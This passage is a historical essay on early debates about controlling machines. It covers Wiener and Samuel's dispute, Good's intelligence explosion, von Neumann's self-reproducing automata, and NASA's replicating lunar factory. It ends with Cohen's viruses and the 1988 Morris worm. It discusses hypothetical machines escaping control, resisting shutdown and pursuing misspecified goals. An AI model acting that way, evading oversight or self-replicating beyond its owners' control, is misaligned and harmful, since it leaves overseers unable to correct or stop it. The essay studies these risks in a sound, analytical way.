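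Turing (1951) went further in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. He supposed for the sake of argument that people could build thinking machines. These would probably soon outstrip human powers, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. At some stage, he said, we should "expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. In another BBC talk that May, he said that even if people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, our species would feel greatly humbled. *Mocking AI Panic*, an *IEEE Spectrum* article, quotes his view that the prospect was remote but "not astronomically remote", and that it would almost certainly come within a thousand years if it came at all.

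Turing did not ask anyone to stop building learning machines, and he expected intellectuals to object mainly out of fear for their jobs. Public debate still centered on whether machines could think, which Turing, Jefferson and two others discussed on BBC radio in January 1952. Turing died in 1954 without having said how people might keep control of learning machines.

### How a program came to beat its programmer

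Wiener discussed control in a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. *Science* printed it on 6 May 1960 as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960).

Wiener began by rejecting the view, which Hartree had defended, that nothing can come out of a machine except what people have put into it. He attributed this view to the man in the street. He thought it dangerous because people inferred from it that they could interrupt a machine at any time and change what it was doing. He argued that learning machines already do things their makers did not foresee, and do them faster than their makers can follow. To stop a machine before it does harm, people must first know that harm is coming, and by the time they have worked that out the machine may have finished.

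Wiener's evidence that machines can surprise their makers came from a program that learned to play checkers, written by Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM. A game offers about 10⁴⁰ choices, according to *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), too many for any computer to examine. The program therefore looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach. Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) calls this score a "figure of merit". The programmer picked features that seemed to matter, such as having more pieces than the opponent or more freedom to move. The machine multiplied each feature by a weight, added up the results and chose the move with the highest total.

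A program with fixed weights keeps making the same mistakes, whereas a learning program searches its earlier games for weights that would have separated winning positions from losing ones. Suppose it uses only two features, the lead in pieces and the lead in available moves, with starting weights of 5 and 1. Its record contains one position from a game it lost and one from a game it won.

| Position | Lead in pieces | Lead in available moves | Score with weights 5 and 1 | Score with weights 2 and 1 |
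|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the lost game | +1 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| From the won game | 0 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

The original weights rank the losing position above the winning one. If the machine cuts the weight on pieces from 5 to 2, the scores match the results. The next time it can capture a piece but would be hemmed in as a result, it will decline, so an opponent who used to win by offering that piece no longer can. The programmer chose the two features but not the new weight. Samuel's real program used many more features. It also learned during play, by comparing its first score for a position with the score it reached after looking several moves further ahead.

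Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. His estimate was, if anything, cautious, since Samuel gave a figure of 8 or 10 hours of machine play in his 1959 paper. Samuel also wrote that he had given the program an incomplete list of features without specifying how much each one mattered, or even whether it was an advantage or a drawback.

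Wiener concluded that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of the people who make them, but his checkers example does not show this. A program that beats Samuel at checkers is doing what Samuel wanted, and he could switch it off between moves with no consequence beyond losing the game. Wiener also admitted that the program was clumsy in the endgame. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, he said that the machine had systematically beaten its inventor only until the inventor "learned a little more about checkers". The game shows that people can build a machine whose choices they cannot predict, but Wiener needed a further argument to show that they might be unable to stop it.

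### Why an off switch may not help

Wiener also argued that although people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, they cannot necessarily do so in less time than the machine takes to act, or even within a given number of generations. He compared them to a driver who sees the wall too late to brake.

An off switch protects people only if the time *h* they need to notice, understand and respond is less than the time *m* the machine needs to do irreversible harm. Faster computers reduce *m*, and learning increases *h* because the people in charge no longer know why the machine does what it does.

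Wiener's argument drew on his earlier work on feedback. People correct their actions by seeing the effects, so they need information as well as strength. Patients with locomotor ataxia have sound muscles but cannot stand up, because they can no longer sense the position of their bodies. In the same way, Wiener wrote, we may not know when to turn a machine off until it is too late. Turing had talked of cutting the power at strategic moments, which requires someone to recognize those moments.

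Designers can require a person's approval before a machine takes each important step, or fit an automatic brake. Wiener did not discuss these remedies in the paper, and said only that our understanding of machines should keep pace with their performance. Requiring approval does help, but it gives up some of the speed people wanted from the machine, and it protects them only if the person approving can tell a good step from a bad one. An automatic brake requires designers to state beforehand what counts as danger, and Wiener thought people were likely to get that kind of instruction wrong.

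### Asking for the wrong thing

Wiener expected people to use learning machines to decide when to fire nuclear weapons. Such a machine could not learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them to train it would probably wipe out humanity. It would have to learn from war games, as officers do. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including national survival.

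Wiener's other example was a bottle factory. If the owner programs it for maximum productivity, it may bankrupt him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He loses his money because he told the factory to maximize bottles when he wanted profit. Wiener offered the example as another case of people finding out too late, but the factory's speed matters little. Six months is plenty of time for an owner to visit his warehouse, and a slow factory would also have ruined him if he had watched only the output figures.

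A machine can therefore fail people by pursuing a sensible goal too quickly for anyone to correct its mistakes, or by pursuing a badly stated goal at any speed. The missile machine would have both faults. Wiener also recalled W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. If people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

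Wiener also made a much bolder claim in the paper. He argued that slave owners had wanted their slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together", and many clever Greek slaves must have dominated their Roman masters. As machines became more capable, he argued, the rule of machines that Butler had foreseen would come closer. This comparison is weaker than the rest of the paper because a slave has wishes of his own before anyone gives him an order. Wiener did not explain where a machine would get such wishes, and the examples of the missile machine and the bottle factory do not depend on them.

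Wiener ended with the duty of scientists. He argued that an individual scientist works within a process so long that fifty years of it are like a day in one person's life, so he can see very little of where his work leads. From this, Oppenheimer had concluded that scientists should answer for the soundness of their results and not try to judge the effects. Wiener thought they had to keep trying to judge those effects, however poorly they did it. He accepted that incomplete knowledge is better than none, but denied that this always justifies rushing to use the new powers it brings.

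### Samuel's refutation

Samuel, who had written the program that Wiener used as evidence, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He reused Wiener's title and added the words "A Refutation".

Samuel first disputed who held the view that Wiener was attacking. People who worked with computing machines had accepted it since Babbage's time, he said, and it was not a mistake of the man in the street. He agreed that machines can exceed some of their designers' limits and be dangerous, but only in the sense that a car can outrun its designer and kill people. He denied that machines could be original in Wiener's sense or surpass human intelligence.

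Samuel's main argument, in an extract reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, was that a machine "does not possess a will". He wrote that it is not a genie and does not work by magic. He held that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones it has derived from them by rules the programmer laid down. A program may modify its own rules, and another program may govern how it does so, but a person has to start the chain, however long it grows. Samuel argued that to think a will could appear somewhere along the chain is to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

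Samuel agreed that people should give a machine the purpose they really want, but he thought this was easy. Someone who wants the house at 70°F in the morning should set the thermostat to 70, not 32, and can then go to sleep without worrying that the furnace will choose 32 on its own.

Samuel also allowed for an apparent exception. Some researchers planned to build networks of randomly connected elements, loosely modelled on the brain, and train them by reward and punishment. Nobody would know how such a network had arranged its connections, so its behaviour would be unpredictable and might be dangerous. He was not worried, because the largest networks then possible were closer to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. He wrote that if such machines ever became practical, their implications would need a much closer look than he or Wiener had given them. The most capable AI systems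 of the 2020s are neural networks, though engineers design their overall structure and train them by other methods.

Samuel's argument about will answers the passage about slaves well, but it barely addresses the rest of Wiener's case. Samuel's own 1959 paper supports the claim that a program can make choices its programmer did not foresee. Calling the new weights "subsidiary intentions" explains where they came from but does not help anyone predict them. Samuel also supported Wiener's point about speed when he told Burck in 1964 that the checkers program beat him because it made in a few seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. If so, nobody could check such an analysis before the machine acted on it, which is enough to support Wiener's warning.

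The thermostat is also a convenient example because it has only one number to set, its owner knows what 70 degrees feels like, and a mistake means a cold morning. A government cannot express what it wants from a war as one number or try out different settings first.

The two men were closer on responsibility than they sounded. If the machine's intentions are always the programmer's, the programmer is also to blame when something goes wrong. Wiener also held people responsible, telling U.S. News & World Report that if they let machines outsmart them, it would be suicide and not murder.

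Samuel held his position for more than twenty years. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962) he called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". By 1964 he expected machines to design more powerful machines, but only after people had shown them how. He told Burck that instructing a machine to be intelligent seems to take greater intelligence, or at least greater understanding, than the machine will show. He conceded that someone might build an independent artificial brain, but thought it about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

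*Fortune* gave another reason for calm by estimating that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. Burck's article puts the brain at 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each. At those prices, the copy would cost roughly $10 billion, less than the United States spent on going to the Moon.

In 1981, long after Wiener's death, Samuel commented on him again for P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's papers. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel 1981), he described Wiener's later attitude as an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and his fears as largely unjustified. In a revised draft he went further and accused people who followed Wiener's later view of blaming the computer for human failings. But he admitted there that a million-fold reduction in the size of components was bringing many human tasks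 within the computer's reach, and that this would probably have made Wiener more worried. He also thought that Wiener's account of what automatic factories would do to society was still valid. Samuel was right that none of the disasters had happened by 1981. But no army had yet given a learning machine the power to launch missiles, so Wiener's conditional warning had not been tested.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

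I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the war, carried the argument further in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Its successors could do the same, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

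Unlike Wiener, who wanted people to slow down, Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century. He estimated its value to the world at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but admitted that he was not certain whether that value was positive or negative.

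The argument is valid only if each machine can improve on the last by a worthwhile amount. If every generation is 10 per cent better than the one before, the fiftieth is more than 100 times as good as the original. But if each improvement is half the size of the previous one, all the later improvements together add no more than the first. Good called the explosion unquestionable without showing which case was more likely. Samuel believed that a teacher must understand more than the machine he teaches. If so, there could be no explosion, since each designer would produce something less able than itself. But Samuel's own program had outplayed him at checkers, so his belief fails for at least one narrow skill.

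The condition about docility is stranger, because Good relied on the machine to explain how people should control it. They would need to trust the explanation before they had any control. They would have no reason to do so unless the machine was already docile, in which case they would hardly need its advice. Good thought it curious that people so seldom raised the point outside science fiction, but he proposed no way to meet the condition. According to the writer James Barrat, Good wrote in 1998 that he now suspected "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". AI researchers today call the process he described recursive self-improvement, and some of them warn the public about it.

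### Headlines without a policy

Newspapers had covered Wiener's lecture at once. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, which treats such alarms as a recurring panic, reproduces a clipping about him headed "Machines That Think Held Evil". Another clipping, from 1960, reports the reply under a headline that IBM experts saw no threat in electronic brains. Readers could easily have thought the dispute was between an eccentric professor and a computer company.

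By 1964 Wiener sounded milder. He told U.S. News & World Report that robots taking over the earth was science fiction, unless people decided to leave everything to the machine. He thought computers would not learn more than people for a long time, if ever. He saw the real danger as intellectual laziness, and guessed people used computers intelligently in only 10 per cent of cases. He was as firm as before about nuclear weapons. He said there were no experts in atomic war because nobody had experience of one, so any artificial rule for scoring success was likely to be wrong. He wanted systems that would show the results of pressing the button in many different circumstances and indicate when not to press it, rather than when to press it.

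The magazine had also asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, whether people should stop the technology before it was too late. Fano answered that stopping it would be like trying to keep a river from the sea, and that people could only build dams to control the flow. Wiener agreed that people could not unlearn what they knew about computers, but he pointed out that countries do not have to use every new weapon as soon as they have it.

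Burck's article in *Fortune* that October gave the fullest survey of researchers' opinions. Marvin Minsky of MIT believed that intelligent problem-solving machines might well dominate the coming era. Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology stood by his 1957 forecast that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, although no program yet played better than an advanced novice. Burck quotes neither man on whether such machines could be controlled. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had called Butler's chapters on machines "disturbingly prophetic" in 1953, according to Gonçalves. Two years later he, Minsky and two colleagues wrote the proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name, without mentioning any danger.

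The psychologist Ulric Neisser took a different view from both the optimists and Samuel. He told Burck that he was worried because machines do not think as people do. If they did, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. A human official is supposed to do the right thing in a situation nobody expected, but a computer can deal only with situations its programmer foresaw. David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, writing in *Science*, added that people would be tempted to let a computer's neat answers replace their own judgement. They also feared that military systems would react so fast that the officers nominally in charge would have no time to decide. This was Wiener's argument about speed, which did not require the machine to have a will or even to learn.

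Burck thought these warnings valid but one-sided, because they came from supposition rather than experience. He reassured his readers that business used most computers, and that a company that let a machine do its thinking would lose out to smarter competitors. His argument is fair for a badly run warehouse but does not apply to a missile force, which cannot learn from a series of failures and whose commanders may rely more heavily on fast machines because their rivals do. About military use, Burck said only that experts were already studying the problems raised by the speed of computers.

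No government inquiry, regulation or research programme is known to have come out of the dispute. Wiener's other warning, that automation would cause unemployment, got much more attention. *The Triple Revolution*, a 1964 memorandum on automation and incomes, was discussed in more than five hundred newspapers and magazines within about a year, by the magazine *Modern Age*'s count, and Congress set up its commission on automation in the summer of 1964. Politicians could see unemployment in monthly figures and hear about it from voters. The best-known learning machine played checkers, and none had yet harmed anyone by escaping its owners' control.

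## Self-reproducing machines, from von Neumann's theory to the 1988 Internet worm

I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to design its own successors. A machine might also copy itself without being intelligent, and people worried about that long before computers existed. Samuel Butler raised the idea nine years before *Erewhon*, in a letter that a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed on 13 June 1863. He suggested that people were creating their own successors, and that machines, which still needed human help to reproduce, might one day grow reproductive organs. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces this fear through novels and scientific speculation up to the 1950s. Most of the writers it discusses thought machines would inevitably keep evolving. Of these writers, only the Czech playwright Karel Čapek considered at any length how people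 might control the machines' reproduction, in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), where the formula for making robots is kept in a factory safe.

### A machine that carries its own description

John von Neumann, the Princeton mathematician, gave the first rigorous account of how a machine could copy itself. Von Neumann (1951), in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the text of a lecture he gave on 20 September 1948, began with a puzzle. Living things reproduce without becoming simpler each generation, but machines that build other machines should become simpler, because each must contain a full description of the machine it builds as well as the tools to carry the description out.

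Making an exact copy seems even harder. If a machine works from a plan of itself, the plan is one of its parts, so a complete plan would have to include a plan of the plan, a plan of that plan, and so on forever.

Von Neumann imagined his machine in a reservoir where about a dozen kinds of simple parts float in large numbers. He gave it three units:

- a constructor, A, which builds any machine whose description it receives;
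- a copier, B, which duplicates any description without acting on it;
- a controller, C, which runs the other two in the right order.

The constructor is universal in the same sense as the computer Turing described in 1936, which can imitate any other computer given the right description. The constructor can build machines larger than itself because a larger machine needs only a longer description.

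Let D stand for the three units together, and I(D) for a description of D. This description covers only the units and leaves itself out, so it is finite. Someone now inserts I(D) into D. The controller has the constructor read I(D) and build a second D, which as yet has no description inside it. It then has the copier duplicate I(D), puts the duplicate into the new machine and releases it. In symbols:

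D + I(D) → [D + I(D)] + [D + I(D)]

The machine avoids the regress by using one description in two ways. The constructor carries out the description as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The same method works in English. Anyone who follows this instruction will write it out again: Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write these words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

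Von Neumann pointed out that the description does roughly the job of a gene, and that the copier performs the basic act of reproduction by duplicating the genetic material. He said this nearly five years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. Cells also use DNA in two ways, as instructions and as something to copy. He thought the comparison was limited because a natural gene probably contains only general cues, not a complete description.

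The scheme also allows for change. If the description covers the three units and an additional device, such as a pump, the machine will make both a copy of itself and a pump. An accidental change to the instructions for the three units will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce, but if the change is to the instructions for the pump, the offspring can still reproduce and all the descendants will inherit the altered pump. If occasional changes are improvements, the machines can become more complicated over many generations without anybody designing them.

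Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain threshold of complexity can make only simpler machines, while those above it can make machines as complicated as themselves or more so. He called this a set of very crude steps towards a theory, and gave no way to measure where the threshold lies. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that he regarded copying alone as trivial, since crystals do it without ever becoming more complex, and that he was looking for what matter needs in order to evolve.

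Samuel and Good disagreed about whether a machine could produce something more capable than itself. The threshold counts against Samuel, because it shows that a maker need not be more complicated than what it makes. But a more complicated machine is not necessarily more intelligent, and von Neumann's machines would improve by accident, so the threshold gives little support to the rapid intelligence explosion Good had in mind.

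The theory was far from a working machine. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the self-reproducing machines of the 1940s and 1950s, notes that von Neumann left fuel and repair out of his theory. Before his death in 1957, he worked out one detailed design, a pattern on a grid of squares that changes step by step according to fixed rules. The machine and its description would have filled about 200,000 squares, too many for any computer of the time, and nobody ran even a simplified version until 1995.

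### Why von Neumann thought bans would fail

Von Neumann's account of the construction contains no warning, although the controller's last job with the new machine is to "turn it loose". He was the opposite of Wiener in his dealings with the armed forces. He had advised them since 1940, his computer played a key part in building the hydrogen bomb, and President Eisenhower appointed him to the Atomic Energy Commission.

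But von Neumann did worry about technology. In 1955 *Fortune* asked eminent Americans to imagine the country in 1980, for a series called "The Fabulous Future". According to The Free Press, contributors such as Adlai Stevenson and Earl Warren were mostly optimistic. Von Neumann was less so in his essay, *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He argued that industrial societies had absorbed the strains of new technology by spreading over more of the globe, and that they were now running out of room. A weapon or an industry could already affect the whole Earth. He thought carbon dioxide from coal and oil might have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, and he expected people to begin changing the climate on purpose within a few decades and to find military uses for it. He did not mention self-reproducing machines.

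Von Neumann called forbidding the worst technologies a pseudosolution. He argued that useful and harmful techniques were too closely related for anyone to separate them for long. When governments tried to keep secret military science apart from open science, the separation lasted perhaps five years, and a ban would have to last much longer. It would also have to be worldwide, because any country that cheated would gain an advantage. But an authority strong enough to enforce it could exist only if nations had already settled the quarrels that made the ban necessary. He added that prohibition went against the spirit of the industrial age, and he thought people would accept it only after the disasters they feared had happened.

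Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he doubted that the wish to do so would last, since the revulsion after 1918 had faded within twenty years. The remaining option, as he saw it, was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". In his closing lines, reprinted in the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note*, he called it unreasonable to ask for a complete recipe and named only patience, flexibility and intelligence as the qualities people would need.

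Von Neumann's own computer is good evidence for his view. It helped to build the hydrogen bomb and also improved the understanding of the weather, and no ban could have prevented the first use without also preventing the second. The failed United Nations talks on atomic energy also fit his account. Governments' distrust of one another increased the need for an enforcing authority but also kept them from agreeing on one.

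Later events only partly support von Neumann's doubts about banning technologies. A convention opened for signature in 1977 prohibits changing the environment as a weapon of war, which covers the climatic warfare he had predicted. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and production of the main ones later almost stopped, although refrigerators and spray cans had depended on them. Neither treaty required a world government. Both were easier than the bans von Neumann had in mind, because nobody had a working climate weapon to give up and chemical companies could sell substitutes. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention on biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, much as he would have expected. Bans on particular technologies seem to hold where a cheat would gain little, so some that von Neumann would have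 ruled out may be workable.

Von Neumann's own remedy, day-to-day judgement, also has a weakness. It works only if people can correct their mistakes, and they may be unable to recall a self-replicating system. Oddly, he did not consider such systems, although he had published the theory of them only four years earlier.

### Artificial plants and a factory on the Moon

The first physical replicators were toy wooden blocks, which the British geneticist Lionel Penrose described in 1957. When someone shakes the blocks in a channel, they stay separate unless the channel already holds a linked pair, which tips other blocks into position so that they link up in the same way. Penrose wanted to show how simple the earliest life might have been. His blocks could replicate only if someone supplied more blocks and shook them. But when he showed a film of his models at a genetics congress in Montreal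 in 1958, the *Montreal Gazette* warned of an artificial replicator getting out of control and called the implications "tremendous—and a little terrifying".

In *Scientific American* in 1956, the American mathematician Edward F. Moore proposed what he called artificial living plants, machines that would take materials from air, water and soil, run on sunlight, and build copies of themselves. Their owners would harvest them for the valuable substances they had made. According to *From Idea to Reality*, Moore thought a research programme might achieve this in five to ten years for $50–70 million, or in several decades for hundreds of millions if things went badly. He suggested starting on seashores and moving on to deserts, the ocean surface and Antarctica.

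The plants were appealing because repeated doubling would spread the cost of developing the first one over many copies. At a minimum, Moore wanted their number to double faster than money at compound interest, which takes about fourteen years to double at 5 per cent. If the plants doubled every year, one would become 1,024 in ten years and more than a million in twenty. If developing the first had cost $60 million, that would come to about $59,000 per plant after ten years and $57 after twenty.

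Moore also saw that larger machines would reproduce more slowly. A plant twice as long, wide and tall takes eight times as much energy to build but collects only four times as much sunlight, so it needs twice as long to copy itself. He therefore wanted the machines to be small, or at least very thin. They would also need wheels or a propeller so that new copies could move away from their parent machines before the shore filled up.

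He ended with the problems such machines might cause. He discussed the economic and social ones briefly and gave the ecological ones only one sentence, although the machines were meant to swim and to reproduce along the world's coasts. His main precaution was to prevent the plant from evolving, "lest it take on undesirable characteristics".

Von Neumann had shown that a machine can still reproduce if the error is in its instructions for making a by-product. In Moore's self-reproducing plants, the by-product is what the owner wants. A plant that lost the ability to make it could spend all its energy on copying itself, and its descendants would soon outnumber the useful plants. To prevent this, the owners would need either nearly perfect copying or a way to inspect every new plant, even as the number of plants on the beach doubled every year.

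In 1957 the German computer pioneer Konrad Zuse proposed a workshop that could reproduce all its own machines and then make smaller and smaller versions of itself, down to microscopic size. Engineers returned to the idea when they began to discuss molecular replicators.

NASA made the most thorough study of self-reproducing machines in the summer of 1980, when it brought together university researchers and its own engineers for about ten weeks at Santa Clara, California, to consider advanced automation in space. One team designed a factory that would reproduce itself on the Moon. A rocket would land a "seed" weighing about 100 tons, and its robots would dig up lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, make parts and assemble them, all on solar power. The team aimed for the factory to copy itself in about a year. People on Earth could let the factories multiply until there were enough,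 then switch them to making other goods.

The team found that the factory could make nearly everything it needed but would probably still have to import a few difficult components, such as electronics. They treated this dependence as an engineering problem, but it would also have been the simplest way to keep control, since a factory that cannot make its own circuits stops reproducing when deliveries stop. Making the factory more self-sufficient would have weakened that control.

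The proceedings, edited by Robert Freitas and William Gilbreath, also considered how to limit the machines' numbers and whether people could always switch them off. The team thought that a simple factory would be easy to shut down, but that a sufficiently capable system might be able to prevent it. Wiener had raised a similar worry twenty years earlier, and it now appeared in an official publication. NASA printed the proceedings in 1982 but did not build any such machines. The agency had been struggling to pay for the space shuttle, and nothing suggests that fear of losing control was the deciding factor.

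### An argument from an empty sky

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler used the idea of self-reproducing machines to argue that intelligent beings do not exist anywhere else in the Galaxy. He reasoned that any advanced civilisation could build a probe that travels to another star, copies itself using material there and sends the copies on. Its descendants would reach every star in the Galaxy within about 300 million years, a small fraction of the Galaxy's age. Since nobody has seen such a probe, Tipler concluded that no civilisation had ever sent one.

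According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar travel, Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that such probes are too much like viruses for anyone sensible to build. The probes would endanger their makers and every species they met, and would eventually consume a large part of the Galaxy's raw material. Sagan and Newman concluded that other civilisations must have realised this and chosen not to build them, and that people on Earth will do the same when they have the technology.

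Their scenario, in which probes consume the galaxy, depends on how fast the probes multiply, and they assumed a much higher rate than Tipler did. Without limits on growth, fewer than 130 doublings would turn a one-ton probe into a fleet heavier than all the stars in the Milky Way. But probes must travel to find more material, and because they cannot travel faster than light, the volume of space they can reach grows only with the cube of time, which is far slower than doubling.

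Sagan and Newman's argument about prudence is weaker, because it requires every civilisation in the Galaxy's history to have been careful and to have stopped its own careless factions. Tipler's argument needs only one reckless civilisation. A reader of Centauri Dreams objected that nuclear weapons also look suicidal, yet people built tens of thousands of them. Another reader suggested building replicators with a fixed limit on copying instead. Many human cells have such a limit, and 40 doublings of one cell still give about a trillion. The limit would restrain a probe as long as the probe copied it accurately, but cancer cells show that a replicator can lose such a limit and flourish.

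Freitas, who had edited the NASA study, drew a more modest conclusion in 1983. He wrote that an orderly sky rules out civilisations that use greedy, highly visible technology, but that there might still be millions of quieter ones. His conclusion seems better supported, because the absence of probes is evidence about how often anyone builds a certain kind of probe, but very little evidence about why.

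### Programs that copied themselves

Replication is easier in software than in physical machines. Von Neumann's machine had to find and assemble parts, but a program can copy itself into any free memory it can reach, and the host computer can already carry out its instructions. In von Neumann's terms, the host supplies the constructor, and the program needs to contain little more than its own description.

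From January 1953, the Norwegian-Italian researcher Nils Barricelli experimented with self-reproducing numbers on von Neumann's computer in Princeton, working at night when it was free from defence calculations. He filled its memory with numbers that copied themselves into nearby positions, but only with the help of other numbers. *From Idea to Reality* reports that groups of numbers began to reproduce together, repair damage and mutate, and that some lived as parasites on others. The numbers could not spread beyond the machine because it was not connected to another.

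By the 1980s many computers were connected, and their users exchanged programs freely. In November 1983 Fred Cohen, a graduate student at the University of Southern California, demonstrated what his supervisor, Leonard Adleman, called a virus. Cohen defined it as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a possibly modified copy of itself. With permission, he tested one five times on a shared university computer, and each time it gained every user's access rights within an hour. After hearing the results, the administrators banned further security experiments on the machine, and managers of several other systems refused to let him run tests on theirs.

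Cohen also proved that no program can detect every virus. If someone wrote a perfect detector, someone else could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then spreads if it is labeled harmless and does nothing if it is labeled a virus. The detector would be wrong either way. The proof still allows for software that catches most viruses. The only certain protection Cohen could find was to stop users from sharing programs or passing on what they had received, which would have removed most of the reason for connecting computers. Von Neumann had claimed that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and here the sharing that made connected computers useful also let viruses spread.

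Cohen's case also shows a limit to prohibition, because cautious administrators could stop only students who asked for permission.

### The worm of November 1988

A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, without attaching itself to another program. John Shoch and Jon Hupp, two researchers at Xerox, used worms to share work among idle machines. In 1982 they reported that one had gone wrong overnight and crashed about a hundred machines. They stopped every copy with a message they had prepared as a precaution.

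On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto the Internet, which at the time linked mainly universities, laboratories and military sites. He released it through a computer at MIT to hide its origin. The worm got into other machines by exploiting known kinds of software weakness and by guessing users' passwords. It destroyed no files. According to the appeal judgment, Morris wanted to show how poor the network's security was.

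Morris had intended the worm to spread slowly and unnoticed. Before installing itself on a computer, it checked whether a copy was already there. Morris worried that administrators might protect their machines by faking a "yes", so he programmed the worm to ignore that answer one time in seven. This slowed the build-up of copies but did not limit it. A computer that the worm reached seventy times would end up with about ten extra copies, and he had badly underestimated how often the worm would reach the same computer. Overloaded machines became very slow or crashed.

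When Morris realised what was happening, he called a friend at Harvard, and they sent an anonymous message explaining how to kill the worm. The network was so clogged that the message arrived too late. Many sites disconnected themselves for protection, which also cut them off from advice. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere analysed the worm's code and circulated fixes, and most sites had recovered within a few days.

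Nobody knows how many computers the worm reached, partly because restarting a machine removed both the worm and the evidence of it. The usual figure is 6,000, or a tenth of the Internet. Paul Graham, a friend of Morris's, wrote in 2005 that he was there when someone came up with this figure by guessing that the network had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected ten per cent of them. The astronomer Clifford Stoll, who surveyed the network at the time, counted about 2,000 infected machines within fifteen hours. The cost is also uncertain, with estimates for individual sites ranging from $200 to more than $53,000.

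A Cornell commission reported in February 1989 that Morris had written and released the worm alone. It concluded that he probably had not meant to damage files or stop computers from working, but had ignored the obvious risk. The commission rejected the claim that he had done the public a service by exposing the weaknesses, because specialists already knew of such weaknesses. The university suspended him.

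Federal prosecutors charged Robert Tappan Morris, who had released the worm, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. In January 1990 a jury in Syracuse, New York, convicted him, the first jury conviction under that law. He faced up to five years in prison, but the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Morris appealed, arguing that the government had to prove he intended to cause the damage as well as to enter the computers. In March 1991 the appeal court disagreed. Prosecutors had to show only that he had deliberately gained access without authority, and he was responsible for the resulting loss whether or not he had intended it. Morris could not use Bridgman's defence, that other people decide how to apply a discovery, because nobody else had used his program to do harm after he released it. The court did not restrict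 research on self-copying programs, and Cohen's authorised experiments would have remained lawful.

During the outbreak, administrators had not known whom to call or whose repairs to trust. Within about a month, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, had set up a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to collect reports of attacks, find the right experts and send out warnings. Other organisations and countries soon formed similar teams. Von Neumann had recommended much the same kind of remedy, a permanent staff making small decisions as each problem arose. This approach suited the worm because the program could not change its methods and owners could switch off and clean their machines. The AI replication tests of the 2020s are partly meant to check whether those two conditions still hold.

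## Biologists who paused their own work: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Administrators ended the 1988 worm outbreak by disconnecting computers and cleaning them. In 1974, molecular biologists had worried about bacteria that would be harder to stop if they escaped from the laboratory. Some of them asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, although no accident had happened. City councillors and senators were soon arguing about the experiments too.

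### Joining DNA from different species

DNA is the molecule that carries a cell's hereditary instructions. Recombinant DNA is made by joining pieces of DNA from different sources, often from species that could never breed with each other. Singer (1977), in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, describes a typical experiment. A biologist uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries apart from its chromosome. She cuts DNA from another species, such as a frog, so that its ends stick to those of the plasmid. She then seals the joins with a second enzyme and puts the enlarged ring into a living bacterium.

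Whenever the bacterium divides, it copies the frog's DNA along with its own, so all its descendants inherit the addition, just as the descendants of von Neumann's self-reproducing machine would inherit the pump. Biologists can get as many copies of a gene as they want this way, and the bacteria may also make a useful protein, such as human insulin.

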